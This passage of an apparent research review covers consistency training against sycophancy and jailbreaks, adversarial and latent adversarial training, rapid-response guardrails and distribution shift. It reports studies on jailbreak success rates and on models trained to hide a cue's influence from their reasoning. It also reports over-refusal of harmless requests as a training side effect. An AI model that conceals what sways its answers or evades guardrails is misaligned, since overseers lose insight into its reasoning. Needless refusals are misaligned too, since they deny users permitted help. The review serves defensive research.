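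GPT-3.5 is now an old model. The researchers also left out a few cues that had little effect on it, so the results describe cues to which the model was already susceptible.

### When the user's guess is always wrong

Irpan and colleagues applied the method to four of Google's Gemma models and to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its step-by-step thinking switched off. They also introduced a variant called activation consistency training. It leaves the model's answers alone and trains its activations, the numbers that each layer passes on to the next. It minimises the average of

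‖h(prompt with cue) − h₀(prompt without cue)‖²

over all layers and over the words that both prompts share at the end. Here h₀ gives the activations before training and h gives them during training.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested. The questions came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was not in the training data.

| Model | Untrained | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
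|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods helped the Gemma models by about 10 to 15 points, and accuracy on unmodified MMLU questions mostly stayed level or rose slightly. The gains on Gemini were small. After output training, Gemini still chose the user's wrong answer on 10.8% of questions, about as often as it chose any wrong option when there was no cue. The comparison also lacks a model given the same amount of further training on clean prompts, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to cues.

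These experiments support training a model on its own answers. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on responses that GPT-3.5 had written for the earlier study, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. It also avoided the user's wrong answer less often than before, in 81.4% of cases.

A more serious problem is that the user in the training prompts, as Irpan and colleagues describe them, always prefers an incorrect answer. Suppose the model answers 80% of four-option training questions correctly and its mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. The user's choice then matches the saved answer about 7% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess, so the model can learn to rule out whatever the user suggests.

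Neither sycophancy measure would reveal this, because one uses only wrong suggestions and the other includes none. Irpan and colleagues report no test with users who are right. Chua and colleagues chose most of their training cues at random, so their training was less likely to teach the model to contradict them, but they also tested it only with wrong cues.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, made the missing comparison using a different cue and training method. Their cue was a claim about popular opinion, such as "90% of people believe option X is better". They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, only on prompts where the crowd was wrong, and measured how often its answer stayed the same after they added the cue. Training raised this share from 63.6% to 84.2% when the crowd was wrong, but lowered it from 90.4% to 71.2% when the crowd was right.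 The model had partly learned to distrust the crowd, so testing it only with wrong cues would have made the training look like a clear success.

Irpan and colleagues' experiments on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals, show another drawback. They trained separate copies of the models to respond to a disguised harmful request as they would to a plain one. Output training cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini from 67.8% to 2.9% on one test set. But Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that only look dangerous. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on one set and from 98.1% to 73.1% on another. Activation training kept the share answered on the second set at 95.2% but left the attack success rate at 52.2%. The two sets of harmless requests had only 86 and 105 prompts, and Irpan and colleagues expect that adding such requests to the training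 data would reduce the needless refusals.

### Rewarding a model for ignoring the crowd

In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues made the crowd's opinion right half the time, which is no better than guessing because each question had two options. They used reinforcement learning to train the model on 4,637 questions about mathematics, physics, law and chemistry. The model wrote eight responses to each question, and the training made responses like those with above-average scores more likely.

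A correct answer earned 1 point and a response in the required format earned 0.1. When the crowd was wrong, the model gained another 0.5 points for a correct answer and lost 0.5 for following the crowd. When the crowd was right, the model lost 0.3 points for a wrong answer and gained no bonus for a correct one.

Wang and colleagues argue that under this scheme a model can't gain by taking the cue into account. The data do make the cue uninformative, but their point values still reward a model for contradicting it when unsure. If a model with no idea of the answer follows the crowd, it scores 1.1 half the time and −0.4 the other half, an average of 0.35. If it goes against the crowd, it scores 1.6 half the time and −0.2 the other half, an average of 0.70.

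The table shows Qwen3-4B's accuracy in per cent on 432 test questions from other subjects. In each cell, the first number is for cues that point to the right answer and the second is for cues that point to the wrong one. For position, the first number is for questions where the correct option comes first and the second is for questions where it comes second. The supervised model trained on the same cued questions, paired with written examples of correct reasoning.

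| Cue | Untrained | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular opinion (in training) | 83.8 / 70.1 | 85.2 / 80.5 | 91.9 / 83.3 |
| Claim by an authority | 82.5 / 73.1 | 85.9 / 74.2 | 87.9 / 75.6 |
| Distracting information | 78.8 / 45.9 | 79.7 / 80.5 | 77.5 / 85.0 |
| Position of the correct option | 93.2 / 47.7 | 75.0 / 75.0 | 90.4 / 40.9 |

If a model ignored a cue, the two numbers in a cell would be about equal. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between them for popular opinion from 13.7 points to 8.6, so the model followed popular opinion less but had not started to go against it, despite the scoring.

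For authority claims, the gap grew from 9.4 to 12.3 points. Accuracy with a wrong authority rose by 2.5 points, which Wang and colleagues count as transfer. But accuracy without any cue rose by 7.4 points, from 77.0% to 84.4%, so the model may just have become better at the questions. In a separate test, adding a correct expert endorsement raised accuracy by 7.3 points before training and by 12.7 points after it. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model checks such claims rather than rejecting them blindly. But the result seems inconsistent with their definition of independence, under which an endorsement should make no difference.

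The largest apparent transfer is for distracting information, where accuracy with a misleading cue rose by 39.1 points, but the starting figure of 45.9% is doubtful. The untrained model has the same accuracies, 78.8% and 45.9%, on the validation questions, even though those come from different subjects and its accuracy without cues differs by 11 points between the two sets. On two other question sets, MedQA and HellaSwag, the gains against distracting information were only 1.5 and 4.0 points. The gains against authority claims were larger on these two sets than on the original test questions, at 9.0 and 16.5 points. Some transfer is therefore likely, but its size depends heavily on the test.

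Wang and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B don't support their further claim that supervised training fails to generalise because it teaches surface patterns. The supervised model did nearly as well as the reinforcement-learning model when distracting information was the misleading cue (80.5% against 85.0%), and far better on position when the correct option came second (75.0% against 40.9%). It also had the smaller gap on the trained cue, at 4.7 points.

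The position result needs some caution because the supervised models have identical accuracies for both positions in every table, which could mean that the researchers averaged the two. The supervised figures also appear to come from 128 questions rather than 432, since they are all whole multiples of 1/128. Each would then have a margin of error of about 7 points.

The claim fits the smaller Qwen3-1.7B much better. Supervised training lowered its accuracy without cues from 84.3% to 52.1%, close to guessing. The example responses may be the cause. In a sample of 50 responses from the supervised model, 89% included phrases about thinking independently, but only 12% used any knowledge of the subject, down from 34% before training. Chua and colleagues avoided this risk by using the model's own reasoning as the training target.

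Two older methods also did about as well as reinforcement learning on the held-out cues. When the cue was a wrong authority, accuracy was 75.9% for GroupDRO, 78.3% for invariant risk minimisation and 75.6% for reinforcement learning. With distracting information, all three scored between 84.6% and 85.0%. The kind of training therefore seems to matter less for transfer than Wang and colleagues suggest.

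### Transfer between different failures

All the cues so far affect which answer option the model chooses. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for transfer between failures that are less alike, using one model, Gemma 3 27B. They also added two variants of activation training. One matches the model's attention, which is the weight it gives to each earlier word, and the other matches activity inside the layers that process each word after attention.

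The table shows four failures. The sycophancy ratio is the biased reasoning rate after training divided by the rate before, and jailbreak success is the share of attacks that worked. Frustration is a score from 0 to 10 that another model gave the responses as a simulated user rejected them 20 times in a row. The last column is the increase in compliance with harmful requests when an attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. Lower is better for all four.

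| Training data | What the training matched | Sycophancy ratio | Jailbreak success | Frustration | Forced openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| Sycophancy | Internal activity | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| Jailbreaks | Outputs | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Repeated rejection | Outputs | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Training on jailbreaks reduced the sycophancy ratio from 1.00 to 0.42, although the training data contained no sycophancy prompts. It also nearly eliminated frustration but did not reduce jailbreaks, whose success rate was 0.49 before training and 0.51 after. The model improved on all three held-out failures but not on the one it was trained on, the reverse of the usual pattern.

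It is hard to interpret this result as the model learning to resist misleading context, because the training did not work on the prompts it used. Further training of any kind might explain part of the drop in sycophancy, as it did in Chua and colleagues' control, and this comparison has no such control. The method can also work against jailbreaks. Irpan and colleagues used it on the same model and the same set of harmful requests, though with their own attacks, and cut the attack success rate from 76.4% to 11.0%.

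The third training set taught the model to stay calm when a user keeps rejecting its answers. Frustration fell from 4.50 to 0.54, but jailbreak success rose from 0.49 to 0.87. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep engaging under pressure, which is appropriate with an impatient user but not with someone who insists on dangerous help. On their account, training against one failure also reduces others that need the same correction, but worsens those that need the opposite one.

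That account fits the results in the third row, but the table has only three trained models, and the sycophancy model was trained with a different method from the other two. Its higher frustration score (5.91) may come from the method, since all three kinds of activation training made frustration worse even when Gautam and colleagues trained on frustration itself. The large rise in jailbreaks is still concerning, because a developer who tested the calmer model only for calmness would have released a model that was much easier to misuse.

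Transfer was more reliable within one type of failure. A prompt that lists biographical facts about a harmful historical figure can lead a model to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained a model on facts about one such figure and tested it with 43 other characters. Training on outputs stopped it from adopting any of them, but none of the consistency methods worked when the facts came after the question instead of before it, where they had been in training.

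### One habit or several

If a single internal tendency, such as deferring to whatever the prompt suggests, caused all these errors, then training that weakens it using one cue should also protect against the others. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, looked for such a tendency inside five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using seven of the nine cues from Chua and colleagues' tests. This study is separate from the one on cue selectivity by Gupta, Zhang and Jin.

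For each cue, they took questions that the model answered correctly without it and split them into those where the cue changed the answer to the wrong option and those where the model held firm. They recorded the model's activations just before it answered and calculated a direction,

d = (average when the model gave in − average when it held firm), scaled to length 1.

They then used directions found on some datasets to predict whether the model would give in to the cues on another dataset. The average score for each model was between 0.69 and 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They also subtracted the direction from the activations while the model answered, which corrected 7% to 20% of the errors that the cues had caused. Subtracting a random direction of the same strength corrected under 5%. The directions therefore affect the answers, though they account for only part of the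 cues' influence.

The directions for different cues were not the same, and how much they overlapped depended on the model. The overlap was strongest in Qwen, weaker in Gemma and Mistral, and not statistically significant in Llama or OLMo. In Llama, the directions for a user's suggested answer and for the model's own earlier wrong answer were partly opposite, although both cues draw the model towards a stated option. This fits the weak transfer between those two cues in GPT-3.5, but GPT-3.5 was not among the five models, and the match may be a coincidence.

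The separate directions could still have a common cause. Gupta and colleagues compared each model with its base version, the text predictor that developers then train to act as an assistant. In four of the five families, the base version gave in to the cues on fewer than 5% as many questions as the assistant. For Llama, the counts were 11 and about 5,950. Some of this difference could arise because the counts include only questions that a model answers correctly without the cue, and base versions may answer fewer questions correctly. But the activations of base versions also contained much weaker signs of the cues. Learning to be an assistant may therefore teach a model to take account of all kinds of context, and it may then process each kind through partly separate internal routes.

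Different kinds of consistency training can change a model in different ways, even when they target the same cue. Irpan and colleagues found that output training and activation training reduced sycophancy about equally, but output training moved the model's activations on prompts with and without the cue further apart. Gautam and colleagues found that the three kinds of activation training changed a model in similar directions, while output training changed it in a different one. Consistency training can thus make a model answer as if a cue were absent without making it process the prompt that way.

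Most of this evidence suggests that models learn several loosely connected habits. A single general habit would not easily explain why GPT-3.5 improved on worked examples but not on paraphrased questions, or why a model that became calmer under rejection also complied with more harmful requests. Memorising specific cues alone would not explain the gains on black squares or on 43 new characters. A more direct test would be to train both Llama and Qwen on one cue and compare their behaviour on the others. If shared directions drive transfer, Qwen should improve on more of them than Llama.

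### Copied mistakes and hidden influence

Consistency training teaches a model to behave with the cue as it does without it, whether or not that behaviour is good. According to Gautam and colleagues, Africa and Mani (2026) showed in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that the method can reinforce a model's existing misalignment. Irpan and colleagues recognised the same danger, and trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused in their plain form.

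Wrong answers pose a milder version of the problem. Suppose a model gets 30% of its four-option training questions wrong without a cue, and the developer then adds a random guess from the user to each question. On a quarter of the questions the model got wrong, the user suggests the correct answer, and the model is trained to repeat its own mistake. The random guesses are uninformative on average, so the model is right to give them no weight in training, but in production a user who disagrees with the model may have information the model lacks.

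The model may also keep following a cue but stop mentioning it. The saved response never refers to a cue because the model wrote it without seeing one. Training on such responses therefore teaches the model to leave the cue out of its reasoning, even when the cue still affects the answer, so checking the reasoning would not reveal the influence.

Chua and colleagues read 1,040 biased responses by hand, which gives some evidence on whether models mention a cue's influence. Among responses swayed by a user's guess, 4% of 84 mentioned its influence before training and none of 42 did afterwards. For faulty arguments, the rate was 14% for the control and 6% for the trained model. Such mentions were so rare from the start that these differences show little. Training also reduced the share of responses that gave a coherent justification for the biased answer, the kind of hidden influence a reader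 would find hardest to spot. On MMLU questions with cues, this share was 27.2% for GPT-3.5 before training, 21.9% for the control and 15.1% for the trained model.

Imran, Gupta and colleagues address the concern in *Consistency Training While Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), where obfuscation means concealing what influenced an answer. As Gautam and colleagues describe it, the method uses reinforcement learning and doesn't need an exact pair of prompts with and without the cue. Judging by the title, it matches how often a behaviour occurs rather than the wording of a saved response, which would leave the model free to mention the cue. Because it doesn't need exact pairs, the method might also help with biases such as answer position, for which a developer can't write a prompt without the cue.

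## Training against anticipated attacks

Most of the experiments so far did not use test inputs chosen to make the model fail. An attacker does choose such inputs, and can keep searching for ones that the training left out. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of the possible variants of an input. If ordinary users send variants at random, its error rate is 1%, but an attacker who can try 300 independent variants has a 95% chance of finding at least one that it misclassifies.

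### The set of allowed changes

The standard defence for image classifiers is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network throughout training and teaches it to classify the attacked pictures correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as

minimise over θ: the average over examples (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)],

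where x is an input, y its label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss and δ a change to the input. S is the set of changes the attacker may make. GroupDRO trains on the worst group, whereas this method trains on the worst version of every example. An algorithm called projected gradient descent looks for that version.

1. Start from a random change within S.
2. Work out how each pixel affects the loss, and move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises it.
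3. If the total change now lies outside S, pull it back to the edge.
4. Repeat several times, then train the network on the resulting picture with its original label.

The most common choice of S, called L∞ noise, lets every pixel value change by up to a fixed limit, often 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. L2 noise limits the overall length of the change, and L1 noise limits the sum of the absolute changes, so a few pixels can change a lot.

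S is the set of changes the developer expects an attacker to make. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed, but the objective does not constrain how the network handles changes outside S. Protection was partial even within S. Under the strongest attacks Mądry and colleagues tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on handwritten digits and 46% on the small pictures of CIFAR-10.

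### When the attack differs from the forecast

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained networks against one kind of attack and tested them against another. A CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ noise classified 71.0% of pictures correctly under that noise, but only about 9% when the attacker could rotate and shift them slightly. A network trained against rotations and shifts scored about 83% on those and 0% under L∞ noise. A network with standard training scored 5.9% under rotations and shifts and 0% under L∞ noise, so training against one attack gave almost no protection against the other.

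Transfer between two kinds of noise was better but lopsided. A network trained against L1 noise reached 53.4% accuracy under L∞ noise, but the one trained against L∞ noise classified only 16.4% of pictures correctly under both kinds.

Tramèr and Boneh also trained a network against L∞ noise and rotations together, using whichever was worse for each picture. It withstood either attack on 65.7% of pictures, far more than the networks trained on one attack, though less than the 71.0% that would have been possible without a tradeoff between the two. Accuracy fell to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with weaker noise, because training had covered each attack only separately. The computation needed for training also grew in proportion to the number of attacks included.

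Their theory shows why a tradeoff can be unavoidable. Data might have one strong feature, equal to +1 or −1, that usually matches the label, and 10,000 weak features. Each weak feature has an average of 0.03 in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of 1. The sum of the weak features then averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.06 changes that average to −300 while barely changing the strong feature. An attacker who can make one large change instead reverses the strong feature and leaves the weak ones almost intact. A classifier that withstands one attack therefore has to rely on the features that the other reverses. Tramèr and Boneh proved that, for attacks of these sizes, no classifier can have an average error below 50% across the two. Real pictures need not have this structure,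 but the tradeoffs in the experiments are consistent with the theory.

### Attacks kept out of training

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, used a more varied set of held-out attacks. They trained 48 networks against eight attacks, mostly on a 100-class version of ImageNet. For networks trained on L∞ or L2 noise, the held-out attacks were the other six: L1 noise, elastic warping, changes to a picture's compressed JPEG form, fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise. An algorithm tuned each attack to mislead the network, and light snow tuned this way did more damage than heavy random snow.

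Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so they scored each network relative to what training on the attack itself could achieve:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack strengths) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack).

A score of 100 means the network did as well as if its developer had known the attack in advance. The table gives selected results, with clean accuracy in per cent.

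| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, limit 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, limit 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, limit 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L∞, limit 16, and L2, limit 4,800 | 68.4 | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

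Mild L∞ training transferred fairly well, adding 65 points on the trained attack and 28 on the held-out ones. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 added another 17 points on the trained attack but lost 5 on the held-out ones, so a developer who tested only L∞ noise would have chosen the stronger training. A general loss of accuracy doesn't explain the drop, because a network trained on L2 noise with a limit of 4,800 had even lower clean accuracy (68.3%) and still averaged 50.5 on the held-out attacks.

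L2 training substantially improved scores against every attack except fog. Adding L∞ noise to the training doubled the computation but raised the held-out average by only 0.2 points. In a separate comparison, AugMix, which involves no attacks, raised the average from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering clean accuracy.

Conclusions about transfer also depend on how strong the test attacks are. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of this work, warns that testing too narrow a range of strengths can reverse these conclusions. L2 training seemed to protect a network from mild elastic warping but failed against stronger warping. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) also found that training against elastic warping transferred poorly and sometimes made networks more vulnerable to other changes.

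In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote the paper under the same title and made the benchmark much larger. They built 19 attacks, chose eight for the main test, and barred developers from training on those eight. An ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 1.6% accuracy against the eight attacks. Training the same kind of network against L∞ noise raised this to 10.0%, and training against L2 noise raised it to 13.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to about 55%.

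Newer networks did better even without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2, a large network, had 0.0% accuracy under L∞ noise but averaged 19.2% on the held-out attacks. DINOv2, a large network pre-trained on unlabeled pictures, averaged 27.7%, slightly more than the 25.8% of a smaller vision transformer trained against L∞ noise. The adversarially trained transformer scored 52.6% on the JPEG attack, which limits the size of each change as L∞ noise does, while DINOv2 scored 14.3%. DINOv2 did better on an attack that overlays coloured polygons, with 46.2% against 8.1%. The comparison can't separate the effects of size, design and pre-training, but it shows that a network could resist the other attacks without resisting the anticipated one, and that accuracy under the anticipated attack was a poor measure of accuracy under the others.

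### Overfitting to the attack itself

Adversarial training can also fail on new images under the same attack used in training. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) tracked error under attack on test images during training. On CIFAR-10 with L∞ noise, test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while error on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet, test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%, though the final figure varied widely. The same thing happened on all four datasets tested, with both L∞ and L2 noise.

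Ordinary training rarely overfits in this way, and developers usually train for as long as they can. In adversarial training, stopping early worked as well as almost anything else. With early stopping, the basic method matched TRADES, a more elaborate method with a published error of 43.4%. Much of the field's apparent progress had come from choosing a good moment to stop. Rice and colleagues chose the best stopping point using the test set, so their lowest errors are slightly understated.

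In *Certified Robust Neural Networks*, Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys (2023) offer a theoretical explanation. The gap between training and test loss in adversarial training equals the gap in ordinary training plus a positive term. The network fits the worst changes to its training pictures, which are an imperfect guide to the worst changes to new ones. Their training method, which also accounts for the limited number of examples, largely avoided the problem when they repeated Rice and colleagues' experiments. But the method doesn't extend the set S, and they warn that a model built for one type of corruption may do badly on another.

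### Updating a filter after an attack appears

For language models, S is much harder to write down, because a jailbreak can be almost any text. Developers often place a separate classifier, called a guardrail, in front of the model to block jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that one fixed guardrail detected only 12% to 50% of attacks from three unfamiliar types.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested a defence in which the developer waits for an attack, without having to predict it, and then quickly trains the guardrail on it. The experiment used six attack strategies and three language models, each protected by the same guardrail. For each strategy, the guardrail's developers saw as few as one successful example. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests, and the guardrail trained on these and on harmless user queries.

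Peng and colleagues found that the updated guardrail cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%. For altered versions of those strategies, which it had not seen, the cut was 93.6%. The protection was strong in both cases, but the remaining success rate, as a share of the starting rate, was about 16 times as high for the altered versions (6.4% against 0.4%).

Each of the six attack strategies in the test had at least one example in the training data, so the experiment doesn't show how the guardrail would handle a seventh. The altered attacks are closer to a new paraphrase of a known cue than to a new type of cue.

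Variety in the training examples helped here too. When the training set contained no imitations and repeated the observed attack to reach the same size, the average success rate across both kinds of test attack was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%. Filters based on text patterns did well on the observed strategies but lost much more of their advantage on the altered ones than the retrained guardrail did.

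The guardrail blocked only slightly more harmless queries than before. This test may understate the increase, because its queries came from the same collection as the harmless training queries, which had already been filtered to remove inappropriate content. Harmless requests that look dangerous would be a harder test. Models refused such requests more often after consistency training on jailbreaks.

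By 2026, systems of this kind were running in production. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guardrail that went through six rounds of updates. A monitoring system checks live traffic for failures on known harms requested in new forms and on new categories of harm, and starts an update once it confirms one. Each update starts from the current guardrail, which also helps filter the new training examples. This concentrates training on cases that are difficult for the guardrail, but it could also let its blind spots persist.

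*GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published attack datasets and research papers at a set interval, such as a week or a month, and automatically adds what it finds to its reference collections. It can therefore prepare for a published attack before anyone tries it on the system. Live monitoring can catch unpublished attacks, but only after they have been used.

### Perturbing activations instead of prompts

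Latent adversarial training is meant to work without examples of attacks. It splits the model into a first part, f, which turns a prompt into activations, and a second part, g, which turns those activations into a reply. An adversary changes the activations directly, and the model is trained to behave well despite the change. Many different prompts may lead to the same internal state, so this training might protect the model from prompts nobody has thought of.

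*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) proposed latent adversarial training for failures that are hard to foresee. It also found that adversarial training on pixels tended to lower a ResNet-50's accuracy under the attacks from Kaufmann and colleagues' benchmark. Kaufmann and colleagues themselves reported gains, so the effect on held-out attacks probably depends on how the network is trained.

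*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) developed a targeted version for language models, which uses prompts paired with a harmless reply y and a harmful reply ỹ. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which used it for comparison with a newer defence, gives the objective as

minimise over θ: max over δ of [L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)], with ‖δ‖ < 6.

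The loss L is low when the model is likely to produce the given reply. The adversary looks for a small change δ to the model's activations that makes the harmful reply more likely and the harmless one less likely. Training teaches the model to favor the harmless reply over the harmful one despite that change. In that comparison, the adversary could alter the activations at four points in the model.

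The developer still has to forecast attacks, but does so by choosing the size of the push δ, the layers where it acts and the harmful replies to guard against, rather than by writing prompts. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) calls the narrow range of behaviours in the training examples a fundamental limitation of the method. It proposes a version without target replies and reports broader protection with no loss of usefulness. If that result holds up, the developer no longer needs to list harmful replies, but the limits on δ still define a set S.

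Another obstacle is the compute that latent training requires. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces it by adjusting a small part of the model and using a reduced copy to find the attacks. The paper tests language models used as classifiers, which output a label, and leaves open-ended replies to future work.

### Speed against breadth

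Peng and colleagues compared rapid-response methods only with one another, so their results don't show whether fast updating beats broad training in advance. A calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a day for 30 days with a new strategy that works half the time on an unprepared system. Broad training in advance lowers the success rate to 10%. A developer who instead updates the guardrail takes two days to detect the attack and respond. The attackers then switch to altered versions of the strategy, which succeed at 6.4% of the original rate. The 6.4% comes from Peng and colleagues' test, and the other figures are invented.

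| Defence | Successes on days 1–2 | Successes on days 3–30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1,400 | 1,500 |
| Broad training | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Fast updating | 100 | 90 | 190 |
| Both | 20 | 18 | 38 |

Fast updating does better than broad training here, but only if the response takes less than about four and a half days. If attackers found an unrelated strategy every two days, each update would come too late and fast updating alone would allow all 1,500 successes. The estimate in the bottom row is also optimistic. It assumes the two defences work independently, but the attacks that survive broad training may be the hardest for a guardrail to recognise.

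The weak point of fast updating is that it depends on detecting attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can recognise a harmful reply after the model has sent it, but an attack that nobody notices never enters the training data, however quickly the developer can respond.

The choice also depends on how much harm a single success can do. The developer has time to respond if an attacker needs a long series of replies, or if most people who find a new attack try it first on something minor. If one reply can cause serious harm, even 38 successes are too many, and Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may then be inadequate. Updating can't prevent the first success of a new strategy, so protection against it has to come from what the developer did beforehand.

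## Comparisons of many models on naturally shifted data

Nobody designs most of the shifts that occur in production, such as those caused when a hospital buys a new scanner or a conservation group moves its cameras to another forest. To study such shifts, researchers test many existing models in the same way on unmodified data from a new source. They choose the source but not how its data differ from the training data, so the test depends less on what they thought to include.

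This evidence is limited because the models differ in more than their exposure to the shift. A network trained on a billion Instagram photographs differs from a standard one in its training images, labels and often size, so a better score doesn't show which of these mattered. To find the cause, researchers have to retrain models, changing one thing at a time.

### Accuracy beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

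In the main study of this kind, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard models, 86 meant to be robust (through adversarial training or special augmentation, for example), and 30 trained on much more data. The natural test sets included ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce the original ImageNet test set, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds.

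Among the standard models, accuracy on the ordinary test set predicted accuracy on the shifted one almost perfectly for ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and very well for ObjectNet (0.95). A method can therefore raise accuracy on shifted data just by producing a better classifier. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues define

effective robustness = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on ordinary data),

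where β gives the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy typically reach.

Suppose model A scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, while model B scores 90% and 76%. If standard models at 80% usually reach 70% on the shifted data, and those at 90% usually reach 81%, then A's effective robustness is +5 points and B's is −5. But B makes fewer mistakes on the shifted data, so a developer choosing between them would pick B.

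For this reason the study also reports relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy on shifted data when a robustness technique is applied to a given model. Effective and relative robustness can have opposite signs. In one test, models had to classify the most difficult of several neighbouring video frames. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points but an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Their accuracy dropped less than expected on the difficult frames, but it was so much lower to begin with that they still ended up less accurate, on average, than the same models without adversarial training.

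### Whether robustness to corruptions carries over

Robustness to synthetic shifts generally did not carry over to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

Some corruptions, including brightness changes and Gaussian blur, predicted natural robustness better than others. But models trained on those two corruptions were not substantially more robust to the new test sets. A corruption can thus be useful for testing a model even if training on it doesn't help much.

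Training on more data was the main exception, though its benefits were small and uneven. Effective robustness was 2.1 points for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes and 1.5 points for networks trained on the Instagram photographs. Of two networks trained on the same 300 million images at Google, one scored 1.1 points and the other −0.2. At best, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5.

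The results differ on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. DeepAugment combined with AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points there. One adversarially trained network reached 22.7 points and also gained 5.7 points in relative robustness, so its absolute accuracy improved too. These gains may arise because renditions lack the fine texture of photographs, which these methods also disturb. That would fit the finding from distorted images that training helps most with shifts similar to those trained on.

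Taori and colleagues covered only seven natural shifts in their main comparison, all in image classification. They also trained models on random subsets of ImageNet as small as 1/32 of the full set. Accuracy fell, but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 stayed the same, so the amount of data alone doesn't seem to explain why some of the larger models were more robust.

### Robustness methods against well-tuned ordinary training

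Many methods try to achieve robustness without a list of biases. They train on data from several domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons, and look for what the domains have in common, hoping it will also hold in a new one. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of these methods with ordinary training on seven datasets. It held out each domain in turn, tried 20 random choices of settings for each method, and repeated everything three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

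The table gives the percentage accuracy on the held-out domains. The researchers used different data to choose the settings for each row. Invariant risk minimisation is the method that did well on the coloured digits described earlier, when it was given the environment of each example.

| Data used to choose settings | Ordinary training, average | Best other method, average | Ordinary training, coloured digits | Invariant risk minimisation, coloured digits |
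|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back examples from the training domains | 67.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training domain in turn | 63.8 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Examples from the test domain | 68.9 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than a point on average, whichever data the researchers used to choose the settings. GroupDRO, which here treated each domain as a group, averaged 65.5% in the first row, below ordinary training. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best published results of more specialised methods.

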